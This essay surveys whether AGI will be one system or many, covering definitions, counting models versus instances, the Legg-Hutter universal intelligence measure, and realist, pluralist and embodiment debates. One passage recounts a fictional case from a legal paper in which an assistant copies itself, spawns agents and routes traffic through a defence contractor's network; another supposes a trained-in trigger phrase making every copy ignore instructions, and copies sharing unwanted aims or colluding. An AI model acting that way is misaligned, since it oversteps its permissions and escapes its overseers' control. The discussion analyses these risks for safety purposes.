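# One AGI or many: software-only, embodied and collective forms of general intelligence, and what they mean for safety

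## Three ways to ask whether AGI will be one or many

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, or a group of AI systems, able to do roughly the full range of tasks people can do. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the term first appeared in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and could take over almost any work that otherwise needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel used it as a book title.

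Researchers disagree about what an AGI would look like. Some expect software that acts only through computers and networks (software-only AGI). Others think general intelligence has to include acting in the physical world through a robot or another machine (embodied AGI). A third group expects many specialised systems that are general only when they work together. The disagreement is usually framed as whether AGI will be one thing or many, but that combines at least three questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others.

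### Kinds, systems and units

The question of kinds is about design. Two AIs differ in kind if they differ in architecture, training method, or the body they control, if any. The question of number is about independence, which depends on how many developers, separately trained models and distinct sets of aims there are. The question of the unit is whether a single model has the general ability or only a group does.

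A model here is one trained set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An instance is one running copy of a model. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account.

The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. Five companies could each train the same kind of language model on similar text, which would give one kind and five systems. One company could run three kinds of system: a language model, a robot controller and a model for designing drugs. A hundred narrow agents from a hundred vendors might together do what none of them can do alone.

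The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the two standard terms for the question of number. A singleton is a world in which one agent or body makes all the most important decisions. A multipolar outcome is a world in which several AGIs, or their owners, hold comparable power. Neither term implies anything about kinds: the agent in charge of a singleton could run as millions of instances, and the rivals in a multipolar world could be nearly identical models. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to each in its imagined societies of artificial superintelligence (ASI), systems that outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything. In one, huge collectives of similar sub-agents share what they learn and cooperate closely. In the other, very diverse specialists and generalists organise themselves through market-like competition.

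Views on whether AGI will be of one kind or many often rest on a prior view of what intelligence is. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) name two such views in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*. Intelligence realism is the view that intelligence is a single, universal capacity on which all systems can be compared. Intelligence pluralism is the view that it consists of many context-dependent capacities with no common scale.

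Two Google DeepMind papers differ on the unit that counts as an AGI. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them general alone, and they describe it as a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents. Genewein and colleagues define an AGI as a system roughly as intelligent as one human. They write that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances, and they set the bar for ASI high partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives. Matija Franklin is an author of both papers, so the difference probably reflects their separate purposes more than a disagreement.

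The choice of unit matters even when testing a single product. Developers deploy a model inside a harness, the surrounding software that feeds it information and carries out its actions. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, tools included, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and because a model on its own behaves differently from the deployed one. They concede that the intelligence testers credit to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

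### One model, 10,000 office agents and 1,000 robots

The counts can differ widely, as a hypothetical case shows. A developer trains one model. Fifty firms rent it and run 10,000 copies as office agents, which write code, answer customers and pay invoices. A warehouse company uses the same model to steer 1,000 robots, one copy per robot.

| Count by | Number | Safety question |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | Could one flaw make every copy fail at once? |
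| Instance | 11,000 | How much can happen at once, and how many running copies would people have to watch or stop? |
| Owner | 51, plus the developer | Who is answerable, and who holds the power? |
| Aim | Unknown, from 1 to 11,000 | Would the copies compete, cooperate or collude? |
| Body | 1,000 | Where could people get hurt, and what could someone physically switch off? |

All 11,000 copies share the same parameters. If training left the model with a weakness, such as ignoring its instructions when given a certain phrase, every copy has it. This can lead to correlated failure, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time because of a shared cause. An insurer who treated the copies as 11,000 independent workers would badly underestimate the chance of a very large loss. The shared parameters also make repair easier, since one corrected model can replace every copy.

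The number of instances is much less stable than the number of models. Genewein and colleagues point out that an operator can copy an AI's memory along with its code, and can start, halt and resume copies. If the warehouse company let each copy steer ten robots, the instance count would drop to 10,100 while the number of robots stayed the same. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes the same problem with cloning and forking, and considers measuring the total amount of computation instead of counting individuals. Total computation is a reasonable measure of how much work AI is doing, though it would not help a court decide which AI caused an accident.

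For courts, the counts by owner and by aim matter most. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a fictional case set in 2030. A user lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because some AI in the chain had routed the connection through a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist. The paper finds no obvious answer to whether the original assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

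Arbel and colleagues divide the legal problem into "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity ties each AI action to a human principal, which corresponds to the count by owner. Thick identity picks out a lasting agent with coherent goals of its own, which corresponds to the count by aim. They think the law will need both, because owners will not be able to supervise everything their agents do and penalizing the wrong agent has no deterrent effect.

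Counting by aim is the hardest. An agent's goals come from its original training, its later training, the operator's instructions, the user's requests and its accumulated memories, and Arbel and colleagues stress that no human fully controls or observes that mixture. Two copies of one model could negotiate against each other for rival firms, while copies of two different models could share a goal on a joint project. The count depends heavily on alignment, the degree to which a system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. If training had given the model an unwanted aim of its own, all 11,000 copies might share it despite their fifty-one different sets of instructions. Most arguments about whether several AGIs would keep each other in check depend on this number, and it is the only one in the table that nobody could look up in the developer's or the customers' records.

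Bodies are easier to count. A robot can crush a hand, and a worker can cut its power. But switching off all 1,000 robots would leave the office agents running, while withdrawing the model would stop both.

### Whether AGI has to include physical skill

The dispute over kinds is partly about how to define AGI. In "Levels of AGI" (2023), an early and much-cited attempt at a definition, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated systems on performance and generality. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) summarises performance as how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a given threshold. Physical abilities add to a system's generality here, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Morris and colleagues did not require them. They did require metacognitive abilities, such as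 learning new skills or knowing when to ask a person for clarification. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel later objected that the scheme classed systems only as "narrow" or "general", and proposed five levels of generality.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) deliberately leaves the body out of its definition. It requires an AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It starts from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results, and weights ten abilities at 10% each. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities, including touch, smell, the sense of bodily movement and motor skill. *A Definition of AGI* drops these four because it aims to measure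 the mind and not its sensors or actuators. The closest it comes to a motor test is moving a pointer such as a virtual mouse.

On this scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail this kind of definition, since it requires parity across the whole profile. Those scores are now too old to indicate how current models would do, but they show that a definition without physical tasks can still be hard to meet.

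The opposite choice appears in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which draws on the same psychological theory and gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability:

generality = 0.5 × (average cognitive score) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

A system with full marks for cognition and none for sensorimotor skill would score 0.5, but it could score 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) goes further and makes having a robot body part of the definition. Its five levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars, start with robots that can do single tasks, and even the lowest level requires a body sturdy enough for the job.

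Google DeepMind's recent papers take different positions between these. Tomašev and colleagues define AGI as able to perform any task that humans can routinely perform, which on a plain reading includes cooking and plumbing. But they allow that a patchwork of agents could hire people for the physical tasks and still count as AGI "in a weaker sense", as long as the agents set the objectives and do the coordinating. Genewein and colleagues require the level of the median human on most "cognitive" tasks and leave progress in robotics out of scope. Burnell and colleagues list ten cognitive faculties and say that a system lagging behind people in any of them does not match the generality of human intelligence. Controlling a body or robotic actuators is only one ability within their faculty of "generation", alongside producing text, speech and computer commands. If testers averaged scores across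 the tasks within each faculty, which the paper describes as the simplest approach, a system without a body might still pass.

Suppose a program did every desk job as well as an expert while no robot could reliably clear a table. Hendrycks and colleagues could call the program an AGI, and an equally able robot that arrived later might count as a second kind. By the LAPITHS formula, the program would be halfway to AGI. It would have no place on the ladder in *Toward Embodied AGI*. So someone who predicts several kinds of AGI and someone who predicts only one may expect the same machines. No one can learn from a definition whether skill gained in software carries over to robots, how many developers will build AGI, or whether their systems will have different aims.

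### The claims of 2026

These differences became a public issue on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", though Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that the company did not officially declare it had built AGI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said outright that AGI had arrived.

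A week later, the AGI Society, which publishes research on general intelligence, compared the claims with the public evidence in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. The older proposals it lists include a Robot Student Test and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Some of the results it collected for Astra are strong, such as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. All of them concern work that software can do through a computer, so a claim that AGI has arrived with Astra is, at least implicitly, a claim about software-only AGI.

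The question of what to count as the unit also arises in the Society's review. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. In the same weeks, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then helped check it. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several systems have shown. That rule is right for judging Astra, but someone who counts the group as the unit would add the systems' abilities together.

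Others disputed the date of AGI's arrival rather than the evidence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came with the first large language models because their range of tasks was already open-ended. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term, answered that a truly intelligent system should learn and reason better from far less reading. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a One Useful Thing review of a later model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Ethan Mollick adopted a definition limited to intellectual tasks that people do on a computer and judged that the model "almost" met it.

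The argument resumed in November, this time about superintelligence. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the proof as machine-verified and adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the result as a sign that superintelligence was on its way. Elon Musk said it was already here, though El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not say which model he meant.

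Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to an 8-year-old. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". Readers objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). These objections have some force against the driving example but don't address his point about robots, which counts against Musk only if superintelligence has to include physical skill.

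## The case for one general kind of intelligence

People who expect only one kind of AGI still expect it to appear in many products. They expect chat systems, research agents and robots to use the same kind of model, with different inputs, outputs and extra training. Their view is only about how many kinds of AGI there will be.

A theory of what intelligence is and a trend in engineering both support the claim that there is one general kind of intelligence. Someone who rejects the theory could still expect one design to dominate because it is cheaper to build and improve.

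### What realists claim

Oldenburg and colleagues divide intelligence realism into three claims. The ontological claim is that intelligence is a single, universal computational process, whatever system it occurs in. The epistemological claim is that scientists can discover this process. The methodological claim is that one can meaningfully rank systems by how closely they approximate it.

Realists think a crow, a person and a language model are all approximate solutions to the same abstract problem, something like achieving as much as possible with limited computation, even if their algorithms differ. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distances and directions it has travelled, while an animal in a forest relies on landmarks. Realists regard both as ways of planning a path under uncertainty. They can also accept that different systems are best under different limits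 on time, memory or energy, so the theory doesn't strictly require ranking every system on a single scale.

If weak and strong systems carry out the same process, methods that align a weak system are more likely to work on a strong one. Oldenburg and colleagues think this assumption underlies scalable oversight, in which developers use AI systems they have already aligned to help supervise more capable ones.

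### Measuring intelligence on one scale

The most exact version of realism is a formula that Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed for comparing agents of any sort. They started from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they arrived at this wording after surveying some 70 definitions by psychologists and AI researchers. The formula turns it into a weighted sum:

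Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E, where w(μ) = 2^(−K(μ))

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from the history so far.
- μ is an environment, meaning a task together with the world in which it takes place. After each action the agent receives an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
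- V(π, μ) is the value the agent achieves, which is the total reward it can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- w(μ) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count most.
- Υ(π), a capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

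Infinitely many environments can't all be given equal weight, so some must count more than others. Legg and Hutter chose weights that reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

A toy case shows how the sum works. Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, with unrealistically short programs.

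| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Office agent's value | Household robot's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a number sequence | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Book a trip on a website | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Clear a table with a robot arm | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Office agent: (1/2 × 0.9) + (1/4 × 0.8) + (1/8 × 0.1) = 0.6625

Household robot: (1/2 × 0.4) + (1/4 × 0.2) + (1/8 × 0.9) = 0.3625

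The office agent is more intelligent than the robot on this measure. The robot's skill at clearing tables adds little to its score because that environment has a low weight. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, to score very low. Chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps statistics on which actions have led to reward would score higher.

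In the formula, a camera, a keyboard and a robot arm are all channels for observations and actions, so bodies have no special status. A robot and a chat system can therefore differ in how much intelligence they have and where they do well, but not in the kind of intelligence.

### The continuum up to Universal AI

*From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter wrote with Genewein and others, uses their measure to place all machine intelligence on one continuum, with superintelligence (ASI) far above AGI and Universal AI at the end. The paper doesn't calculate a score for any real system. It uses the measure to justify leaving the boundaries loose, since nothing special happens at the human level on a continuous scale. To show the size of the gap between AGI and ASI, the paper suggests that an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one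 problem with 2010 technology, and should be perhaps ten times faster. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain.

Universal AI is an idealised agent that Hutter named AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in and gives simpler hypotheses a higher initial probability. After each observation, it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward, averaged over all the hypotheses. It needs no separate rule for exploring because the expected reward already includes the later benefit of what it learns. By construction, no agent has a higher universal intelligence than AIXI under the same weights.

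That doesn't make AIXI the best agent at every task. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, because it would start with none of the knowledge about our world that Google's driving software has from the start. Genewein and colleagues answer that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data. A specialised system might still win on a particular benchmark, they write, but AIXI would overtake it as the range of tasks widened.

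Developers can only approximate AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own to build a modern combustion engine. But they also connect it to today's language models. Predicting data well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, and AIXI's predictions come from an ideal form of compression. A large model trained to predict internet text might therefore roughly approximate AIXI's predictor, to which developers add planning and decision-making. They describe this argument as neither complete nor conclusive.

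A common endpoint is weaker evidence for a single kind of AGI than it might seem. Genewein and colleagues expect real systems to have jagged profiles, strong on some tasks and weak on others, and two such systems could be equally far from AIXI while having little in common. Of the four routes to ASI they describe, only one is scaling up current systems, and another relies on groups of agents. They also suggest, only as a possibility, that an advanced AI could operate bodies ranging from a virtual character to a swarm of robots spread over large distances, much as people operate vehicles and tools.

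### How the weights can reverse a ranking

The main pluralist objection to the measure is that its weights do too much of the work. Suppose we switch to a second reference computer that has the laws of mechanics built in. It needs only 1 bit to describe the table and the robot arm, but 2 bits for the number sequence and 3 for the website. The weights change accordingly, and nothing about the agents does:

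Office agent: (1/4 × 0.9) + (1/8 × 0.8) + (1/2 × 0.1) = 0.375

Household robot: (1/4 × 0.4) + (1/8 × 0.2) + (1/2 × 0.9) = 0.575

Now the robot is more intelligent. Pluralists would say that there is no answer to which agent is really ahead. Oldenburg and colleagues note that adding up weighted scores already assumes that the environments are comparable, which pluralists deny.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem in 2007. Changing the reference computer can alter the complexity of any environment by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one computer imitate the other. This limits the problem but does not remove it, since changes of no more than 2 bits were enough to reverse the order in the toy case.

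*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the problem was worse than the 2007 paper suggested. It proved that a suitable choice of reference computer can push AIXI's score close to zero. The proof uses an environment in which one first action leads to no reward ever and any other leads to the maximum reward forever. The losing action is the one AIXI takes, and the reference computer gives this environment nearly all the weight. A related construction can put any computable way of acting near the top, including doing nothing. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to devise, is "entirely subjective".

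Realists can reply that such reference computers are rigged. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple, natural ones would barely change how highly capable, general machines rank. That may be right, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter describe one attempt that failed because the mathematical object it needed does not exist. Requiring the reference computer to be simple relative to another computer doesn't solve the problem, because that other computer must also be chosen.

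A better reply is that the weights don't matter if one system is best at everything. An agent that scored 0.95 in all three toy environments would beat both the office agent and the robot under any weights. But Leike and Hutter proved that, across all computable environments, no agent can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, because one can always construct an environment where the second agent does better. So the reply works only for a narrower set of tasks, such as those of interest to people. Genewein and colleagues consider this restriction, but warn that imposing it strictly would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

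The restriction is probably acceptable for the question of whether AGI will be of one kind, because it matters little in practice whether a machine could cope with environments that no one will ever meet. But once realists accept the restriction, their case depends on the empirical claim that the tasks people care about have enough in common for one kind of system to master all of them.

### General models in place of specialised ones

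Mathematical results called no free lunch theorems appear to rule out one general kind of intelligence. One of them shows that all programs that learn to sort examples into two classes get exactly 50% of unseen cases right, averaged over every possible way of labelling the examples. Many researchers took this to mean that each problem needs its own specially designed learner.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* that the theorem averages over the wrong problems. Nearly all possible datasets are random noise. At most about one string of bits in 500,000 can be described in at least 20 fewer bits than the string itself. Real data is highly compressible. A model that predicts labels better than chance can also be used to compress them, so no model of limited size can learn labels from a large dataset unless they have a description shorter than the labels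 themselves. When such a description exists, learning is possible, and a learner that prefers simple patterns may do well on very different problems.

Goldblum and colleagues tested this by turning rows from tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, into images and feeding them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The tables had no spatial structure to exploit, yet the networks still learned patterns that held for new cases. They also found that GPT-3 strongly favoured simple number sequences over complex ones, and that untrained language models with random parameters did too.

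These results help explain why one architecture, the transformer, now dominates language, vision and other fields that once had separate methods. They are better evidence for a single kind of learner than for a single trained model, since a company could train separate transformers for speech and for robots and still fit the findings. The experiments also concern prediction, whereas a robot or a research agent must act over many steps as well.

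The trend towards general methods is older than transformers. The reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton described it in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. Each time, this helped for a while, but progress then stalled and methods that could use more computing power did better. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that researchers should rely on search and learning, which seem to keep improving with more computation.

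Sutton's essay, which realists often cite, is about methods and doesn't predict that one model will do everything. His first example of success is the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, which Legg and Hutter use to illustrate very low general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force search on its own fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, and that much of the progress came from making search more efficient. On that reading, Sutton's history shows that general methods tend to win, and it is compatible with many specialised products.

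The evidence for a single model has to come from transfer, in which training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin made this case in a 2026 interview with AGI House, a Californian community of AI developers. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI*, he said that "all of these things are converging to the same general models", and that he would not have predicted this. Google used to need specialised models, but he said its main Gemini language models could now be the best available for mathematics and some scientific questions. He said training on code could improve mathematical reasoning, and vice versa, and he hoped that learning to process images would help with geometry problems posed in text.

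Brin extended the point to the physical world. He thought an AI that could do anything a person can would have to understand and interact with its surroundings, and that this would require world models, which predict the results of the system's actions. He saw Google's Gemini Omni, which generates video, as a step towards a world model, and stressed that Google trains it the same way as Gemini. He guessed that something close to a transformer could become AGI.

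Brin made one exception, saying that Google still needs a specialised model for protein folding. Realists could expect general models to absorb this task eventually, or they could regard AlphaFold as a tool that a general model would use much as a scientist does. Brin gave no figures for how much transfer Google sees, and he has an interest in Gemini's success. His remarks are useful mainly as a report that a leading developer is moving its work into one family of models, and less useful for judging how far skills carry over.

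### What the view predicts

Realism can be hard to test because its supporters can treat any failure as an engineering problem. Oldenburg and colleagues give the example of Microsoft researchers who, in 2023, attributed GPT-4's weaknesses in planning to missing components that further work could supply. That may have been a reasonable judgement about GPT-4, but if every failure is explained this way, realism makes no predictions. Trends over several generations of models are a fairer test.

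If there is one general kind of intelligence, capable models from separate developers should have similar inner workings and become more alike as they improve. Researchers can measure this similarity, although similar training data could also produce it.

Moving a model into a body should also be fairly easy. A model that already understands text, images and video should need much less robot data than one trained from scratch, and the gap should grow with each generation of models. The view would be weakened if every new type of robot still needed nearly as much data as the last, however good the underlying model became.

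Finally, realists should expect few specialist lines of AI to survive because they perform better. Some would survive because they are cheaper or faster to run, as pocket calculators have alongside computers, but that is little evidence against one general kind of intelligence. Stronger evidence would come from fields where a specialised model stays clearly ahead of general ones regardless of cost. Protein folding is one such field by Brin's account, and realists should expect the number of these fields to shrink.

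## The case for several kinds of mind, some of which need bodies

People reject the idea of one general kind of intelligence for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Pluralists think that abilities fit the niche they developed in and can't be measured on a common scale, while supporters of embodiment think that intelligence depends on having a body. A pluralist can accept a program without a body as one more kind of mind, but someone who thinks all general intelligence needs a body should expect a single kind of AGI, which controls a robot.

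### Abilities without a common scale

Oldenburg and colleagues define pluralism as rejecting all three realist claims. They think scientists can understand each ability only in the setting where it developed, because the setting helps make it what it is. A pluralist can still write equations for an ant's navigation and for a person's planning, but doesn't expect one framework to cover both.

Pluralists think the desert ant poses a dilemma for realists. Its way of finding home would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks work better. So, they argue, either there is no best way to navigate, or the best way depends on the surroundings and isn't universal.

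Realists answer that both methods solve the same path-planning problem. Pluralists reply that this problem exists only in the observer's description. On their account, the ant behaves in ways that happened to keep its ancestors alive, without planning anything, and people interpret the behaviour as a solution to a problem of their own. Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate this with ants that follow chemical gradients, which doesn't fit their earlier description of ants that measure distance and direction. The earlier description supports the realists, because an ant that measures its route can miscalculate and miss its nest even if no one is watching.

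The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that one system could contain both methods and choose between them according to the terrain, which is roughly what people mean by general intelligence. Pluralism is more convincing as an argument about limited resources. Limits on time, memory and energy favour different strategies in different places, and an ant with a brain equipped for every terrain would be slower and need more food.

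Octopuses raise another difficulty because much of their neural processing happens in their arms, which act partly on their own. This makes it unclear what a single measure of intelligence should be applied to. Realists can say that the overall process of optimisation is what counts, wherever it takes place. Pluralists object that this assumes intelligence can be separated from the body and its surroundings, which is the point in dispute.

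Oldenburg and colleagues admit that pluralism has a problem. If any mental strategy that helps a creature succeed in its environment counts as intelligence, nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest relying on other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is, and how inventive it is compared with them. This may suit safety work, because regulators need to know what a system could do to people more than how its intelligence ranks. But pluralists who give up the common scale can no longer use it to say that language models fall short of human intelligence.

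Pluralists can still say that language models work differently from people. When a model adds two numbers correctly, they doubt that it is doing arithmetic in the sense that a person is. It may be matching statistical patterns that produce the same answers. The best evidence would come from errors, because two processes that agree on familiar sums could fail on very different unfamiliar ones. Anyone relying on the model would want to know where it fails.

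### LeCun and Hassabis on "general" intelligence

Yann LeCun went further than most pluralists in December 2025, saying on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's sense of being general is an illusion. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, his example was chess, which people play badly because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) gives a fuller version of the argument. A $30 gadget can beat most people at chess, and computers took over the work of mathematicians who once made careers of filling in logarithm tables. Evolution gave people the abilities that helped them survive, which are only some of the possible abilities. LeCun also cites the no free lunch theorems, which he takes to show that any learning system can learn only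 a small number of tasks efficiently.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise somewhat, but argued that a general system's architecture could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is general in this sense, and Hassabis regards both human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

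LeCun and Hassabis both relied on theorems about extreme cases. LeCun's theorems weight all possible tasks equally, and nearly all of those tasks are noise, as the last section explained. Hassabis's argument assumes unlimited time and memory, with which even an old home computer would be general, because it could run any program. Neither argument shows how much human work one system could learn to do with a realistic amount of time and memory.

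LeCun and Hassabis also disagree less than their exchange suggests. LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, which many people would call a prediction of AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, proposes aiming instead for AI that can learn to exceed people at any important human task and can also do tasks that people can't. The paper argues that developers should specialise, but a system able to learn every important human task would be close to what Hassabis calls general.

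LeCun isn't a pluralist in Oldenburg and colleagues' sense either. He thinks intelligence consists of predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. Cats, people and machines could all carry out that one process, so he seems to deny only that any of them can do everything.

### Whether general intelligence needs a body

The claim that AGI needs a body has at least three forms:

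- **Strong:** no system can have general intelligence without a body.
- **Developmental:** a system needs a body while it is learning, but could do without one afterwards.
- **Evidential:** only action in the physical world would show that a system is general.

In *Post-Embodied AI*, Goertzel (2004) calls the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus the most articulate defender of the view that AI needs a body. Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* that separating intelligence from the body makes about as much sense as separating thought from memory. The roboticist Rodney Brooks based a research programme on a similar conviction. In *Position*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) cite his 1991 work as early advocacy for embodiment and mention his walking robots, which imitated the movements of insects. According to Goertzel, Brooks planned to start with simple robots that had simple minds and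 gradually make both more complex. Someone could follow that plan without accepting that AI needs a body, if they expected it to work better than starting with software.

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, defend the strong form. They concede that AI had already reached human level at some intellectual tasks without a body, but they think general intelligence can't emerge without one. One of their arguments is that even abstract planning depends on physical details. A robot can take a route only if the ceiling is high enough and the floor can bear its weight, so a route that works for a child-sized robot may not work for one the size of a truck.

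They also argue that language leaves out most of what it describes. "People can eat pork belly" assumes that the meat is cooked and that the diner has no allergy or religious objection, and a full list of exceptions would be too long to use. Similarly, any explanation of why a banana looks ripe enough to eat ultimately depends on other people having eaten bananas of that shade.

These arguments show that a general system needs a great deal of information about bodies, but not that it needs a body of its own. An architect who has never driven a forklift can still design a warehouse for forklifts using their weight and height. Text also records a great deal of people's experience with bananas.

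The software of 2026 is better evidence against the strong form. Systems without bodies can write programs, operate computers and solve research-level mathematics problems, as the results for GPT-6 Astra showed. This is already a wide range of intellectual work, although performance remains uneven.

Supporters of the strong form could answer that such systems only imitate intelligence. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who in October 2025 called language models "deeply flawed imitators" that people mistake for minds. According to The Decoder, LeCun has made the related objection that people show intelligence by solving new problems without prior training, not by accumulating knowledge. But Astra did well on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, and Claude had no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis to imitate. Humans helped with that proof,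 so it isn't a clean test of independent thought, but it is still hard to explain as imitation.

The other way to defend the strong form is by definition. In an answer quoted by Search Engine Journal, Sergey Brin said that AGI absolutely has to understand and interact with the physical world, but he said this only of AGI defined as AI that can do anything a person can. He personally thinks of AGI as AI that can improve itself, though he thought people who use the other definition were "probably" more correct. The June 2026 headline *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language* (Liang, 2026) attributed something like the strong form to him without that condition.

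Greg Brockman of OpenAI expects AGI to handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, which requires no body. His forecast is compatible with Brin's remark. The strong form is true if AGI has to include physical tasks, but it now looks false as a claim about what intellectual work requires.

### Whether a mind needs a body to learn

Paolo and colleagues accept that language models could be one component of a general system, much like the useful expectations babies are born with. But they object that developers train these models on fixed collections of shuffled data, whereas people learn from a sequence of their own experiences.

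Their best-known evidence is a 1963 experiment with kittens by Held and Hein. One kitten could move a carousel by walking, while another saw the same things but had no control over the movement. Only the active kitten developed normal vision. The result shows that watching isn't enough for a kitten to learn to see, but it is weak evidence about how a machine could learn to do accounts. Paolo and colleagues add that every known intelligence has a body. That is true of animals, but evolution produced all of them, so we can't learn much from them about what a different process could produce.

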